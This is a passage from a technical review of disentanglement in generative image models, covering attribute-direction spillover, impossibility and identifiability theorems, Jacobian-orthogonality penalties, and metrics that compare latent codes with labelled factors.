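A calculation in the linear model suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose the codes are Gaussian and the normals for two attributes have a cosine of 0.5, about the value for age and gender in Progressive GAN. Without balancing, the mean differences also have a cosine of 0.5, and the spillover is 0.5. If we take equal numbers from the four combinations of labels, the cosine becomes −0.14, an angle of 98 degrees, and the spillover falls to 0.2. The directions are now almost perpendicular but still entangled, because balancing the yes/no labels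 does not balance the scores. Among faces labelled male, the older ones still have higher "male" scores on average.

In the same plane, the controls with no spillover are 120 degrees apart, so the near-right angle is a by-product of balancing. Doubinsky and colleagues kept only faces that the classifier labelled with at least 90 per cent confidence, which should reduce the remaining spillover. Sampling noise also pushes the angle towards 90 degrees. With 1,000 codes in 512 dimensions, the noise in a mean difference is nearly as long as the difference itself, and the noise in one direction is almost perpendicular to the noise in another. In this example, this noise would bring the cosine of the angle to about −0.08.

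Even if orthogonality were necessary for independent controls, it would not be sufficient. The entangled-only model has one orthogonal pair of controls that is independent and another that is not. StyleGAN's age and eyeglasses directions are also orthogonal but not independent.

The linear model also contradicts the claim of necessity, since the dual basis gave independent controls about 127 degrees apart.

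### Correlations created on purpose

With photographs, nobody can see what the same network would have learned had age and eyeglasses been unrelated. Träuble and colleagues could make this comparison because they used synthetic datasets and chose the correlations themselves. They drew two factors c₁ and c₂ with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²),

where α matches the ranges of the two factors. The samples cluster around a straight line, and a smaller σ keeps them closer to it. All the other factors varied independently.

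The study covered 4,260 models. Of these, 2,880 were variational autoencoders trained without labels, using six training methods and five correlated pairs of factors. For each model, a score measured how hard it was to separate two factors using the latent coordinates that predict them. A higher score means more entanglement.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
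|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle, in a room | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position, simple shapes | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement rose with the correlation in all three datasets. Since the experimenters set the correlation and kept the training methods the same, this is good evidence that correlated data cause entangled codes. But the effect was large in only one dataset, so its size evidently depends on the images and factors. The effect might not show up in standard disentanglement scores averaged over all the factors.

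In the room pictures, two latent coordinates each mixed object size and viewing angle. At least in this case, the model could still reconstruct images of combinations that had zero probability in training, such as a large object at a small viewing angle. The codes for these images extended the grid formed by the training codes.

A few labels removed much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two entangled coordinates to the true factors, then replaced the coordinates with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, less than 0.02 per cent of the dataset, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next. Another 9,900 labels reduced the first score only to 0.15. Linear regression can fail when the entanglement involves more than two coordinates or when a factor such as colour has no natural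 order, though a nonlinear model sometimes does better. The regression gives better estimates of the factors, but anyone who wants to edit an image must still invert the regression to find the controls.

Weak supervision worked better. The model is trained on pairs of images that differ in one factor, with no label for which one. The training method estimates which latent coordinates the two images share and makes them equal. These models often achieved a perfect disentanglement score even with strongly correlated data. The pairs preserved the correlation. When size changed, its new value was still typical for the viewing angle, so the change was usually small. Changing one factor at a time was enough, even without the rare combinations that Chen and colleagues had to create. Such pairs are easy to get from video of a robot arm but harder to get for a person's age.

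### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow-matching models have since replaced GANs for most image generation. A flow-matching model learns a velocity at every point and follows it from Gaussian noise to an image, so the starting noise can serve as the latent code.

In *Causality–Δ*, Rezvan, Gille and colleagues (2026) provide a modern counterpart to InterFaceGAN's comparison of angles and correlations. They changed the starting noise by a small random amount, ran an attribute classifier on the images from before and after, and recorded how the scores changed together. If J is the Jacobian of the attribute scores with respect to the noise, averaging over random steps gives JJᵀ, whose entries are the inner products of the scores' gradients. This method uses the model's derivatives instead of fitted boundaries. On celebrity faces, the matrix recovered the correlations in the data.

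Correlated attributes in this flow model therefore tend to have overlapping gradients, as they had overlapping normals in Progressive GAN. Following one attribute's gradient will usually change its correlates too. A step that changes the correlates less may still exist, because the dual basis can be computed from the gradients at each code as long as none is a linear combination of the others. Rezvan and colleagues also found weaker correlations when they kept only cases where the classifier responded weakly to small changes. This is consistent with a common cause, but they stress that selecting cases differs from intervening.

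Some researchers still attribute side effects to the angle between directions. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) traces unwanted changes in diffusion-based face editing to non-orthogonal attribute directions, and replaces the directions with an editing network. *FluxSpace* (2024) keeps the directions but subtracts their overlap with the model's prediction for an empty prompt. The subtraction assumes that the model's attention outputs behave linearly, and it protects the image's existing content in general rather than a named attribute such as eyeglasses.

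*SliderSpace* (2025) instead uses directions that are perpendicular in the output. It generates many images for one prompt, converts them to vectors with CLIP (a network that places images and text in a shared space) and finds the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. It then trains one control, or slider, to follow each component. This gives the sliders distinct effects, but correlated attributes can still share a component. For two scores with equal variances and any positive correlation, the principal components are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and moving along either one changes both scores. Träuble and colleagues' autoencoders learned the same kind of axes.

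Many recent controls are LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, instead of vectors added to its latent code. These adapters can also be required to be orthogonal. *DyME* (2025), which uses adapters to remove concepts from a model, notes that making their effects orthogonal on the training prompts does not guarantee separation on other prompts. It therefore also constrains the weights, which guarantees perpendicular shifts in the model's internal representation under certain assumptions. As with the pullback metric, perpendicular shifts can still affect the same attribute.

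In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025), participants compared images from merged adapters with and without strict orthogonality. When image quality was similar, orthogonality did not improve how faithfully the images showed the intended concepts. The paper advises caution about claims that orthogonality separates meanings, but it is weaker evidence about side effects on named attributes because it did not measure them.

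Side effects remain common. In tests on faces, *CASL* (2026) found that other editing methods often changed the person's identity when adding a smile, or altered the background when making hair blond. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) trained read-outs at several stages of a text-to-image model and found that attributes became more entangled from the text prompt to the image latents. Separating attributes better in the text encoder may therefore not keep them separate in the image.

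Other recent work measures the effects of edits instead of the angles between directions. *CompSlider* (2025) and *SliderEdit++* (2026) both move one slider with the others fixed and check whether other attributes change. In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) build this check into training. Their sliders control properties that a formula can calculate from the pixels, such as brightness, contrast and the direction of the light. Training penalises each slider for missing its target and for changing any other measured property.

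The score for lighting direction was the intended change divided by the largest unwanted change, with each property scaled by its natural range. On SDXL, a widely used diffusion model, earlier sliders scored between 0.40 and 0.54 across 553 prompts, so their largest side effect was about twice the intended effect. The new slider scored 1.76. On FLUX.1-dev, a flow model, the best earlier method scored 2.99 and the new one 3.36. The test favours the new sliders because they were trained to keep the same measurements constant, but their largest side effect was still 57 per cent of the intended change on SDXL and 30 per cent on FLUX.

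Chen, Wei and Yin also combined sliders for brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint without training them in combination. When two sliders were active, both properties moved in the requested direction 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.1 per cent for all three properties when three were active.

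## What training leaves undetermined and what an orthogonal Jacobian adds

Chen, Wei and Yin could penalise side effects during training because a formula measured each property. Most generators learn from images alone. Their training rewards them for reproducing the data, and many generators with different controls can reproduce the same data.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot settle the choice. Let z be a code with at least two coordinates, all independent. There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps f from codes to codes such that

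- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- almost everywhere, each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j).

Suppose a generator g(z) has one latent axis for each factor, and a function f mixes the latent coordinates without changing their distribution. The generator g(f(z)) then produces the same distribution of images as g(z), but its axes mix the factors, so the two generators cannot be distinguished from images alone.

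The models in the earlier table labelled "neither" and "entangled only" are such a pair, related by a fixed rotation. A less regular example is a twist of the plane, which turns each point around the origin by an angle equal to its distance r from the origin, in radians:

f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ cos r − z₂ sin r, z₁ sin r + z₂ cos r).

The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on r. The twist rotates each circle of constant r about the origin without changing any areas, so the twisted codes still follow a standard Gaussian.

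A generator with s₁ = z₁ and s₂ = z₂ has independent controls, but twisting each code before it enters the generator removes that independence. The twist rotates the code (1, 0) by 1 radian, which gives scores of (0.54, 0.84). It rotates (2, 0) by 2 radians, which gives scores of (−0.83, 1.82). Moving from the first code to the second, one step along the first latent axis, therefore lowers s₁ by 1.37 and raises s₂ by 0.98. Without the twist, the same step raises s₁ by 1 and leaves s₂ unchanged.

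Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar result in 1999 for independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. ICA can recover the sources up to their order and scale when the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, but not when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains the failure with the Darmois construction. This construction replaces the first observed variable with its rank, the fraction of samples that fall below it, then replaces the second with its rank among samples with the same first value, and so on. The results are always independent and uniform, even when the true sources were dependent, and in general they still mix the true sources. Starting with a different variable gives a different set of "sources".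 The conditional-quantile map for the square with a missing quarter was this construction run backwards.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real generative processes may have structure that favours one solution over its entangled equivalents. Locatello and colleagues likewise conclude that learning disentangled representations without labels can work, but only with assumptions about both the model and the data.

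### Perpendicular axes and perpendicular effects

The twisted generator's latent axes are perpendicular, as they are in any model whose code is a list of numbers, regardless of how the generator uses those numbers.

The columns of the Jacobian, in contrast, show how the output changes along each axis. At the code (1, 0), the twisted generator's columns are (−0.30, 1.38) and (−0.84, 0.54), which are 45 degrees apart. Requiring orthogonal columns at every code therefore rules out the twist.

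If the columns of the Jacobian J are orthogonal, the pullback metric JᵀJ is diagonal, though not necessarily a multiple of the identity. This condition still leaves some ambiguity, because the entangled-only model satisfies it.

Polar coordinates also give a Jacobian with orthogonal columns. If z₁ is a distance and z₂ an angle, the output (z₁ cos z₂, z₁ sin z₂) has Jacobian columns (cos z₂, sin z₂) and (−z₁ sin z₂, z₁ cos z₂), whose inner product is zero. Horizontal and vertical position describe the same plane and also give orthogonal columns, so orthogonality alone is no reason to prefer either description.

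### Why variational autoencoders tend towards orthogonal columns

Nobody designed the variational autoencoder to have orthogonal columns. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace the tendency to a computational shortcut. The encoder's distribution for each image has no covariances between coordinates, so its covariance matrix is diagonal. With a full covariance matrix, one could rotate the latent space, undo the rotation in the decoder and get the same training loss. The diagonal restriction breaks this symmetry in four steps:

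1. The encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, with variance σⱼ² in coordinate j. Passed through the decoder, this noise adds about Σⱼ σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖² to the squared reconstruction error, where cⱼ is column j of the decoder's Jacobian.
2. The pull towards the prior penalises small variances through the term −log σⱼ². For a fixed total penalty, the product of the variances is fixed.
3. Under that constraint, the error is smallest when every σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖² is equal. The minimum then depends only on the product of the column lengths.
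4. Rotating the latent space changes the column lengths but not the volume that the columns span. The product of the lengths is never less than this volume, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder whose columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths are 50 and 3. If the two variances must multiply to 1, the smallest error is 2√(50·3) ≈ 24.5. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees gives squared lengths of 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the error to 52.4. The original columns are not quite orthogonal, so the best rotation would lower the error from 24.5 to 23.2.

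The proof allows a different rotation for each image, but a real decoder cannot set these rotations freely. It also assumes that each coordinate is either precise or unused by the decoder. The resulting approximation to the training loss was accurate to within 3 per cent for over 90 per cent of training on all five datasets that Rolínek and colleagues tested.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, reach the same conclusion through the best covariance for the encoder. For pixels with independent Gaussian noise of variance one, it is approximately

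(I + JᵀJ/β)⁻¹.

An encoder restricted to diagonal matrices can match this only if JᵀJ is diagonal, so training favours decoders for which it is. The formula leaves out the decoder's second derivatives. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, uses an exact version:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) E[JᵀJ − (x − g(z))ᵀH].

Here Σ is the encoder's covariance for the image x, σ² is the pixel noise, H holds the decoder's second derivatives, and E averages over the encoder's distribution of codes. A diagonal Σ does not guarantee that the decoder Jacobian's columns are orthogonal, because the exact formula requires only the average to be diagonal. The columns could overlap in opposite ways at different codes, or the off-diagonal entries of the two terms could cancel.

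Allen also proves that orthogonal columns are not enough for statistically independent factors in the output, because the length of each column must depend only on its own coordinate too. Polar coordinates fail this second condition because turning by a given angle moves a point further when it is farther from the centre.

Even independent factors may not be the ones a user wants. In the linear model with both correlated factors and entangled controls, the columns are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). The smallest noise error is 1.87, and rotating the latent space until the columns are orthogonal lowers it to 1.6. The new axes follow the principal components, as in Träuble and colleagues' autoencoders. Both axes now change both scores, whereas z₂ changed only s₂ before the rotation.

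The pressure disappears when two columns have the same length. Kumar and Poole note that if two of the encoder's variances are equal, rotating those two coordinates does not increase the loss. This may be why Hristov's codes for the ellipse were often rotated, since horizontal and vertical shifts change the image by similar amounts. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L₁ Regularization* (2021) penalizes the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, which can favor one rotation over the others. The absolute values sum to 2.83 for the entangled-only model and 2 for the version with separate axes, while the squares sum to 2 in both.

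### Evidence from trained autoencoders

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the diagonal restriction. They measured how far the columns of the decoder's Jacobian were from orthogonal and how well single coordinates captured single factors, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages for dSprites, a dataset of simple two-dimensional shapes.

| Model | Distance from orthogonality | Disentanglement score |
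|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Plain autoencoder, without noise | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE with full covariance | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | – |

With a full covariance matrix, the β-VAE was nearly as far from orthogonal as a random decoder. The effect was weaker on images of handwritten digits, where the distance from orthogonality was 1.59 for a variational autoencoder and 2.11 for a random decoder. Kumar and Poole also used handwritten digits, and when they allowed covariances within blocks of coordinates, JᵀJ tended to develop the same block structure.

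In a similar test, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*) gave a β-VAE a more flexible encoder distribution, so that its codes could match the independent prior more closely. The average disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on pictures of an object in a room. If independence were all that mattered, the scores should have risen.

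These experiments are good evidence that the diagonal restriction matters, but the restriction does not make the outcome reliable. The β-VAE's score on the room pictures had a standard deviation of 0.30 across ten runs. Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models with diagonal encoders, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the strength of the regularisation mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no dependable way to identify the good models without labels. Kumar and Poole suggest that some runs may have stopped short of the best solution, in which case their uniqueness result would not apply to those runs.

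### Penalties on the generator's derivatives

A GAN has no encoder noise to push its columns apart, so researchers have added penalties to its training. Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, penalise mixed second derivatives. For one output x, the penalty is

Σ_{i≠j} (∂²x/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ)²,

and for an image or a layer of activations they take the largest value over all the outputs. If a mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the effect of zᵢ on that output does not depend on zⱼ.

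Computing every second derivative would be slow, so Peebles and colleagues draw random vectors v with entries of 1 or −1 and estimate the second derivative along each one from g(z + εv) − 2g(z) + g(z − εv). The variance of these estimates is proportional to the penalty, and two vectors are usually enough for a training step.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, penalise overlap between the columns directly:

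Σ_{i≠j} (cᵢ·cⱼ)².

They estimate it from the variance of ‖Jv‖² over similar random vectors. The inner product sums over all outputs, so two latents may change the same pixels as long as the overlaps cancel. Wei and colleagues argue that this suits factors such as shape and size, which affect the same region of an image.

The table applies both penalties to small generators whose outputs are the scores themselves.

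| Generator | Hessian penalty | Jacobian penalty | Does each axis change only one score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: s₁ = z₁; s₂ = z₂ | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Quadratic: s₁ = z₁; s₂ = z₂ + z₁²/2 | 0 | 2z₁² | No |
| Correlated and entangled: s₁ = z₁; s₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ | 0 | 0.46 | No |
| Entangled only: a 45-degree rotation | 0 | 0 | No |
| Twist, at the code (1, 0) | 1.42 | 2 | No |
| Polar: s₁ = z₁ cos z₂; s₂ = z₁ sin z₂ | between 1 and 2 | 0 | No |

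The Hessian penalty is zero for the quadratic example because no term contains both latents. The effect of z₁ on s₂ doesn't depend on z₂, but z₁ still changes s₂. The Hessian penalty is also zero for every linear generator, however thoroughly it mixes the factors. In the quadratic example, the Jacobian's columns are (1, z₁) and (0, 1), and their inner product is z₁, so the Jacobian penalty is nonzero wherever z₁ is nonzero.

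Wei and colleagues say that their penalty also makes the Hessian diagonal indirectly and is stronger than penalizing the Hessian directly. The polar generator is a counterexample because its Jacobian columns are orthogonal everywhere but its mixed derivatives are not zero. Wei and colleagues expand the squared mixed derivative into inner products of columns, some of which pair columns at slightly different codes. Orthogonality at each code makes these products small but not zero, and dividing them by the squared step size can leave a nonzero limit.

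Both penalties changed trained generators. Peebles and colleagues used their Hessian penalty to fine-tune a Progressive GAN on a mixture of shoe photographs and edge drawings. The share of pixel Hessians whose largest entry lay on the diagonal rose from 65 to 81 per cent, and one latent coordinate began to switch between drawings and photographs. Image quality fell, with a standard measure of distance from real images rising from 10.8 to 17.3. On synthetic scenes with four factors, the penalty left about six of the twelve latents active.

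Wei and colleagues compared the methods using a score for how easily a network can tell from two images which latent coordinate changed.

| Dataset | Progressive GAN | Hessian penalty | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and edge drawings | 15.5 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Scenes with one object, four factors | 27.2 | 71.3 | 76.9 |
| Scenes with two objects, ten factors | 25.5 | 42.9 | 48.8 |

The Jacobian penalty did best on all three, although in the two-object scenes its images were further from the real ones than those of either alternative. The score is high when controls have recognisably different effects, even if they don't affect separate attributes. For example, a network could easily tell apart the two axes of the entangled-only model.

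### What independent mechanism analysis guarantees

Gresele and colleagues turned orthogonal columns into a principle for recovering sources. Their example is a party where several microphones record several speakers. The speakers' positions determine how each voice affects the recordings, and nobody has arranged one position to suit another. They call the approach independent mechanism analysis, and they express the idea as orthogonality between the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian. They measure violations at each code with

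Σᵢ log‖cᵢ‖ − log|det J|.

This quantity compares the volume of a box whose sides are as long as the columns with the volume the columns span. It is zero exactly when the columns are orthogonal. It is ½ log 2 (about 0.35) for the twist at (1, 0) and ½ log 5 (about 0.80) for the quadratic example at z₁ = 2. Rescaling individual latents does not change it, which is desirable because no method can recover their scales.

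Gresele and colleagues proved that if the observed variables are dependent, every Darmois solution has a positive average violation of orthogonality, so it can be distinguished from a generator whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns. They also considered false solutions made by converting the sources to Gaussians, rotating them and converting back. If the true generator preserves angles, such a rotation creates a violation unless it only relabels the non-Gaussian sources. When all the sources are Gaussian, the rotation remains undetectable, as in the entangled-only model.

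These theorems exclude only two families of false solutions. In experiments with 1,000 random angle-preserving mixtures of two sources, the measured violation of orthogonality was clearly positive for every learned Darmois solution. Adding this measure to the training objective also improved recovery of five and seven sources. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) finds that ordinary likelihood training pushes the Jacobian's columns towards being orthogonal but also towards being parallel. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to data with more observed variables than sources, such as images.

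### Identifying dependent factors

In 2026, Simon and colleagues proved a much broader result that does not require independent factors. They define factors as quantities that affect the output in orthogonal directions, and argue that this matches what people mean by separate concepts better than statistical independence does. For example, hair length and gender are dependent, but people still consider them separate concepts. The theorem has two main assumptions.

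The first condition is that the generator is invertible and analytic (equal to its Taylor series near each point), with orthogonal Jacobian columns at every code. The second applies to any two candidate generators for the same data. At each output, their Jacobian columns, scaled to unit length, differ by a rotation, possibly with reflections. If this rotation stays constant when each coordinate moves alone from a code, it must also stay constant when they move together. A rotation by the angle z₁z₂ breaks this condition at (0, 0), because the angle stays at 0 when either coordinate moves alone but becomes 1 radian, about 57 degrees, when both move by 1.

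The second assumption is that each factor in the data has a bounded range and that every combination of values within those ranges is possible, much as in the factorised support of Roth and colleagues.

Under these assumptions, any two generators that produce the same data have the same latents, apart from their order and a separate rescaling of each one. The proof compares the generators through the map h that turns one's codes into the other's:

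1. Orthogonal columns in both generators force the Jacobian of h to be a diagonal matrix times a rotation (or reflection) times another diagonal matrix.
2. After rescaling each latent, both sets of codes fill a cube, so h maps the faces of one cube onto the faces of the other.
3. On a face, h cannot tilt directions that lie within the face out of it. This fixes one column of the rotation along a coordinate axis.
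4. In d dimensions, d − 1 faces meet at every edge, which fixes the whole rotation there, up to the order and signs of the axes. It therefore stays constant along the edge.
5. At a corner, an edge leaves in every coordinate direction, so the rotation does not vary when any one coordinate moves. By the extra condition, it does not vary when several move together.
6. An analytic function whose derivatives all vanish at a point is constant, so the rotation is the same everywhere, and h only reorders and rescales the latents.

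The second assumption, the cube, rules out cases that orthogonality alone allows, such as a uniform square rotated by 45 degrees. Simon and colleagues also prove a version for independent factors that allows unbounded ranges if at most one factor is Gaussian.

The researchers tested the theory on synthetic data with three, six and nine factors, training 720 normalising flows (invertible networks that learn a distribution). Without an orthogonality penalty, the flows fitted the data but did not recover the factors. With the penalty of Gresele and colleagues, recovery was often nearly perfect, and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones. Because the researchers built the data to satisfy the main assumptions, the experiments show that training can find the solution when it exists, but not how often real images meet those assumptions.

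Simon and colleagues say that their findings challenge the view that learning without labels is impossible. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues still holds, because it concerns arbitrary generators, and the new result adds the kind of assumptions that Locatello's group had called for. The new result depends heavily on the extra condition, which extends the argument from a corner to the whole cube, and the data cannot confirm that condition. Simon and colleagues defend it as part of what makes factors separate, since a change that appears only when several factors move together would belong to none of them.

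The second assumption fails when some combinations of attributes are missing, as in Karras and colleagues' example of a training set without long-haired men. It can also fail even when no combination is obviously missing. If the latents in the quadratic example were uniform on a square, the scores would fill a curved band, so the possible values of s₂ would depend on s₁.

### When the true factors overlap in pixels

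Even when the training data contain every combination of attributes, the attributes people care about may not change an image in orthogonal directions. In a two-pixel image, raising the overall brightness changes the pixels by (1, 1), while turning up a lamp on the left changes them by (1, 0). These are sensible separate controls, but their effects are 45 degrees apart. Training with a Jacobian penalty would replace them with, say, (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the second control darkens the right pixel as it brightens the left.

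Orthogonality can also permit controls that mix attributes. In the two-object scenes of Peebles and colleagues, one latent coordinate changed the colour of both objects, although the colours varied independently in the data. If the objects do not overlap, recolouring each one affects different pixels, so the two changes are orthogonal. If the changes are also equally large, their sum and difference are orthogonal too. A control that recolours both objects the same way and another that recolours them in opposite ways would satisfy the Jacobian condition just as well as one control per object.

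Changing the output space changes which effects are orthogonal. Peebles and colleagues and Wei and colleagues mostly applied their penalties to the generator's intermediate activations, where two attributes may overlap more or less than they do in pixels. For autoencoders, the reconstruction loss determines which effects are orthogonal. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that these models separate factors because distances between images under that loss happen to match the factors the dataset's makers chose. One can then design datasets where they don't match.

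The match is imperfect even for simple shapes. For an upright ellipse, a small horizontal shift and a small vertical shift change the pixels in orthogonal directions, because the overlaps on the left and right sides cancel. If the ellipse is tilted by 45 degrees, the overlaps no longer cancel, so the Jacobian columns for horizontal and vertical position are not orthogonal, even though a viewer still sees the two as separate factors.

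## Metrics that compare a code with labelled factors

Researchers usually test whether an autoencoder has separated the factors by comparing its codes with labels. They encode artificial images whose factors y₁ to yₙ they know, such as an object's size and colour, and calculate how well the code's coordinates z₁ to z_d match those factors. These tests do not involve changing the code or examining the generator's output.

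Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, distinguish three properties that a score can measure:

- Modularity: each coordinate depends on at most one factor.
- Compactness: each factor affects as few coordinates as possible, ideally one.
- Explicitness: the code contains all the information needed to recover the factors.

A low compactness score is not always a fault. An angle stored as its sine and cosine is modular but not compact. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that this can be the better choice, because a single number would have to jump from 360 degrees back to 0.

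### Holding a factor fixed

The β-VAE score, which came out with the training method of the same name, measures modularity. For each batch, one picks a factor and generates L pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else. The average absolute difference between the two codes,

(1/L) Σ |z − z′|,

gives one number for each coordinate. A coordinate that stores only the shared factor has an average of zero. A linear classifier then tries to identify the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

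Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found a model that scored 100 per cent without storing one of the factors, the orientation of a simple shape. It used three coordinates for the shape's horizontal position, vertical position and size. When none of the three averages is near zero, the classifier can work out by elimination that the shared factor is orientation.

Their alternative, the FactorVAE score, takes four steps:

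1. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
2. Fix one factor k at a random value, generate a batch of images, and find the coordinate j that varies least.
3. Repeat this many times, and let V_jk count how often coordinate j varied least when factor k was fixed.
4. For each new batch, predict the factor with the largest count for the coordinate that varies least. The score is the share of correct predictions.

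A factor can no longer be identified by elimination, because each factor needs a coordinate that varies least when that factor is fixed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used batches of 64 images and left out unused coordinates, those with a variance below 0.05.

Both scores can be perfect even when every coordinate mixes factors. Suppose two independent factors have the same distribution, with variance one, and the code rotates them by 30 degrees, so z₁ = 0.87y₁ − 0.5y₂ and z₂ = 0.5y₁ + 0.87y₂. Fixing y₁ leaves z₁ with a variance of 0.25 and z₂ with 0.75, and fixing y₂ swaps these variances. With large batches, both scores reach 100 per cent. At 45 degrees the two variances are equal whichever factor is fixed, so both scores drop to 50 per cent, which is chance for two factors.

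The interventional robustness score (IRS), from Suter and colleagues, measures how far other factors can shift a coordinate. It sets factor yᵢ to a value, then also sets the other factors, and records the largest resulting shift in the mean of zⱼ. The score is

IRS = 1 − (largest shift from setting the other factors, averaged over yᵢ) / (largest shift from setting all the factors).

In the code rotated by 45 degrees, z₁ = 0.71y₁ − 0.71y₂. If both factors range from −1 to 1, y₂ can shift z₁ by 0.71 and both factors together by 1.41, so the IRS is 0.5. *L-VAE* (2025) classifies the IRS as a measure of both modularity and explicitness.

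### Information and prediction

The mutual information gap (MIG) comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each factor, it takes the coordinate with the most information about that factor and subtracts the information in the runner-up:

MIG = (1/n) Σₖ [I(z_first; yₖ) − I(z_second; yₖ)] / H(yₖ).

H(yₖ) is the factor's entropy, the most information any coordinate could hold about it. The gap measures compactness, because it is large only when a single coordinate holds most of the information about each factor.

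The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) uses the same idea but measures prediction instead of information. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) describes fitting a linear regression between each factor and each coordinate, then taking the gap between the two highest R² values (the share of variance explained) for each factor. The score is the average gap over all factors. For categorical factors such as shape, the usual version compares classification accuracy instead.

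Eastwood and Williams proposed three separate scores in 2018, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). One trains a model to predict each factor from the whole code and records the importance R_jk of coordinate j for factor k, for example the size of a regression weight. Dividing each coordinate's importances by their sum gives shares P_jk, and

Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ P_jk logₙ P_jk.

Dⱼ is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The disentanglement score measures modularity by averaging Dⱼ over the coordinates, with each coordinate weighted by its total importance. Completeness measures compactness in the same way, but uses each factor's shares of importance across the coordinates and logarithms to base d. Informativeness measures explicitness by how accurately the model predicts the factors.

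DCI scores depend on the chosen predictor. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) warns that scores from decision trees are highly sensitive to settings such as tree depth, which some papers do not tune. DCI and MIG are still standard. *GDLAM* (2026), which learns codes for robot actions, uses both and estimates mutual information by sorting the values of each continuous variable into 20 bins.

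### Two codes that the scores misjudge

The table gives the scores for two small examples. The first is the code rotated by 45 degrees, the same mixing as in the entangled-only model. In the second, two balanced yes/no factors agree 80 per cent of the time, and the code is perfect, with z₁ = y₁ and z₂ = y₂.

| Score | Property | Code rotated by 45° | Perfect code, dependent factors |
|---|---|---|---|
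| β-VAE | Modularity | 0.50 (chance) | 1 |
| FactorVAE | Modularity | 0.50 (chance) | 1 |
| IRS | Modularity and explicitness | 0.50 | 1 |
| MIG | Compactness | 0 | 0.72 |
| SAP, using R² | Compactness | 0 | 0.64 |
| DCI disentanglement | Modularity | 0 | 1 |
| DCI completeness | Compactness | 0 | 1 |
| DCI informativeness | Explicitness | 1 | 1 |

In the rotated code, both coordinates hold the same amount of information about y₁, so the gap is zero. Each coordinate is also equally important for both factors, so DCI disentanglement is zero too. But the two factors still lie along perpendicular directions, and rotating the code back by 45 degrees would separate them completely.

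Chen and colleagues wanted MIG to penalise rotated codes. The score of zero is fair if someone uses the axes as controls, but not if they can choose other directions.

The lower scores in the second example are harder to defend because the code records each factor correctly. Each factor has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing y₂ leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about y₁. By recording y₂, z₂ therefore also holds 0.28 bits of information about y₁, which reduces the mutual information gap to 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. SAP falls to 0.64 because the factors have a correlation of 0.6, or to 0.20 if it uses classification accuracy. DCI disentanglement stays at 1 as long as the predictor uses only the matching coordinate.

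The scores can disagree even more with larger codes. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports that a rotated code scored 0.96 on the β-VAE metric, 0.34 on FactorVAE, 0.17 on MIG and 0.40 on DCI disentanglement. A random code scored 0.33 on FactorVAE, so that metric barely distinguished the two. Another entangled code scored 0.83 on FactorVAE but only 0.18 on MIG and 0.28 on DCI disentanglement.

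### Allowing for dependent factors

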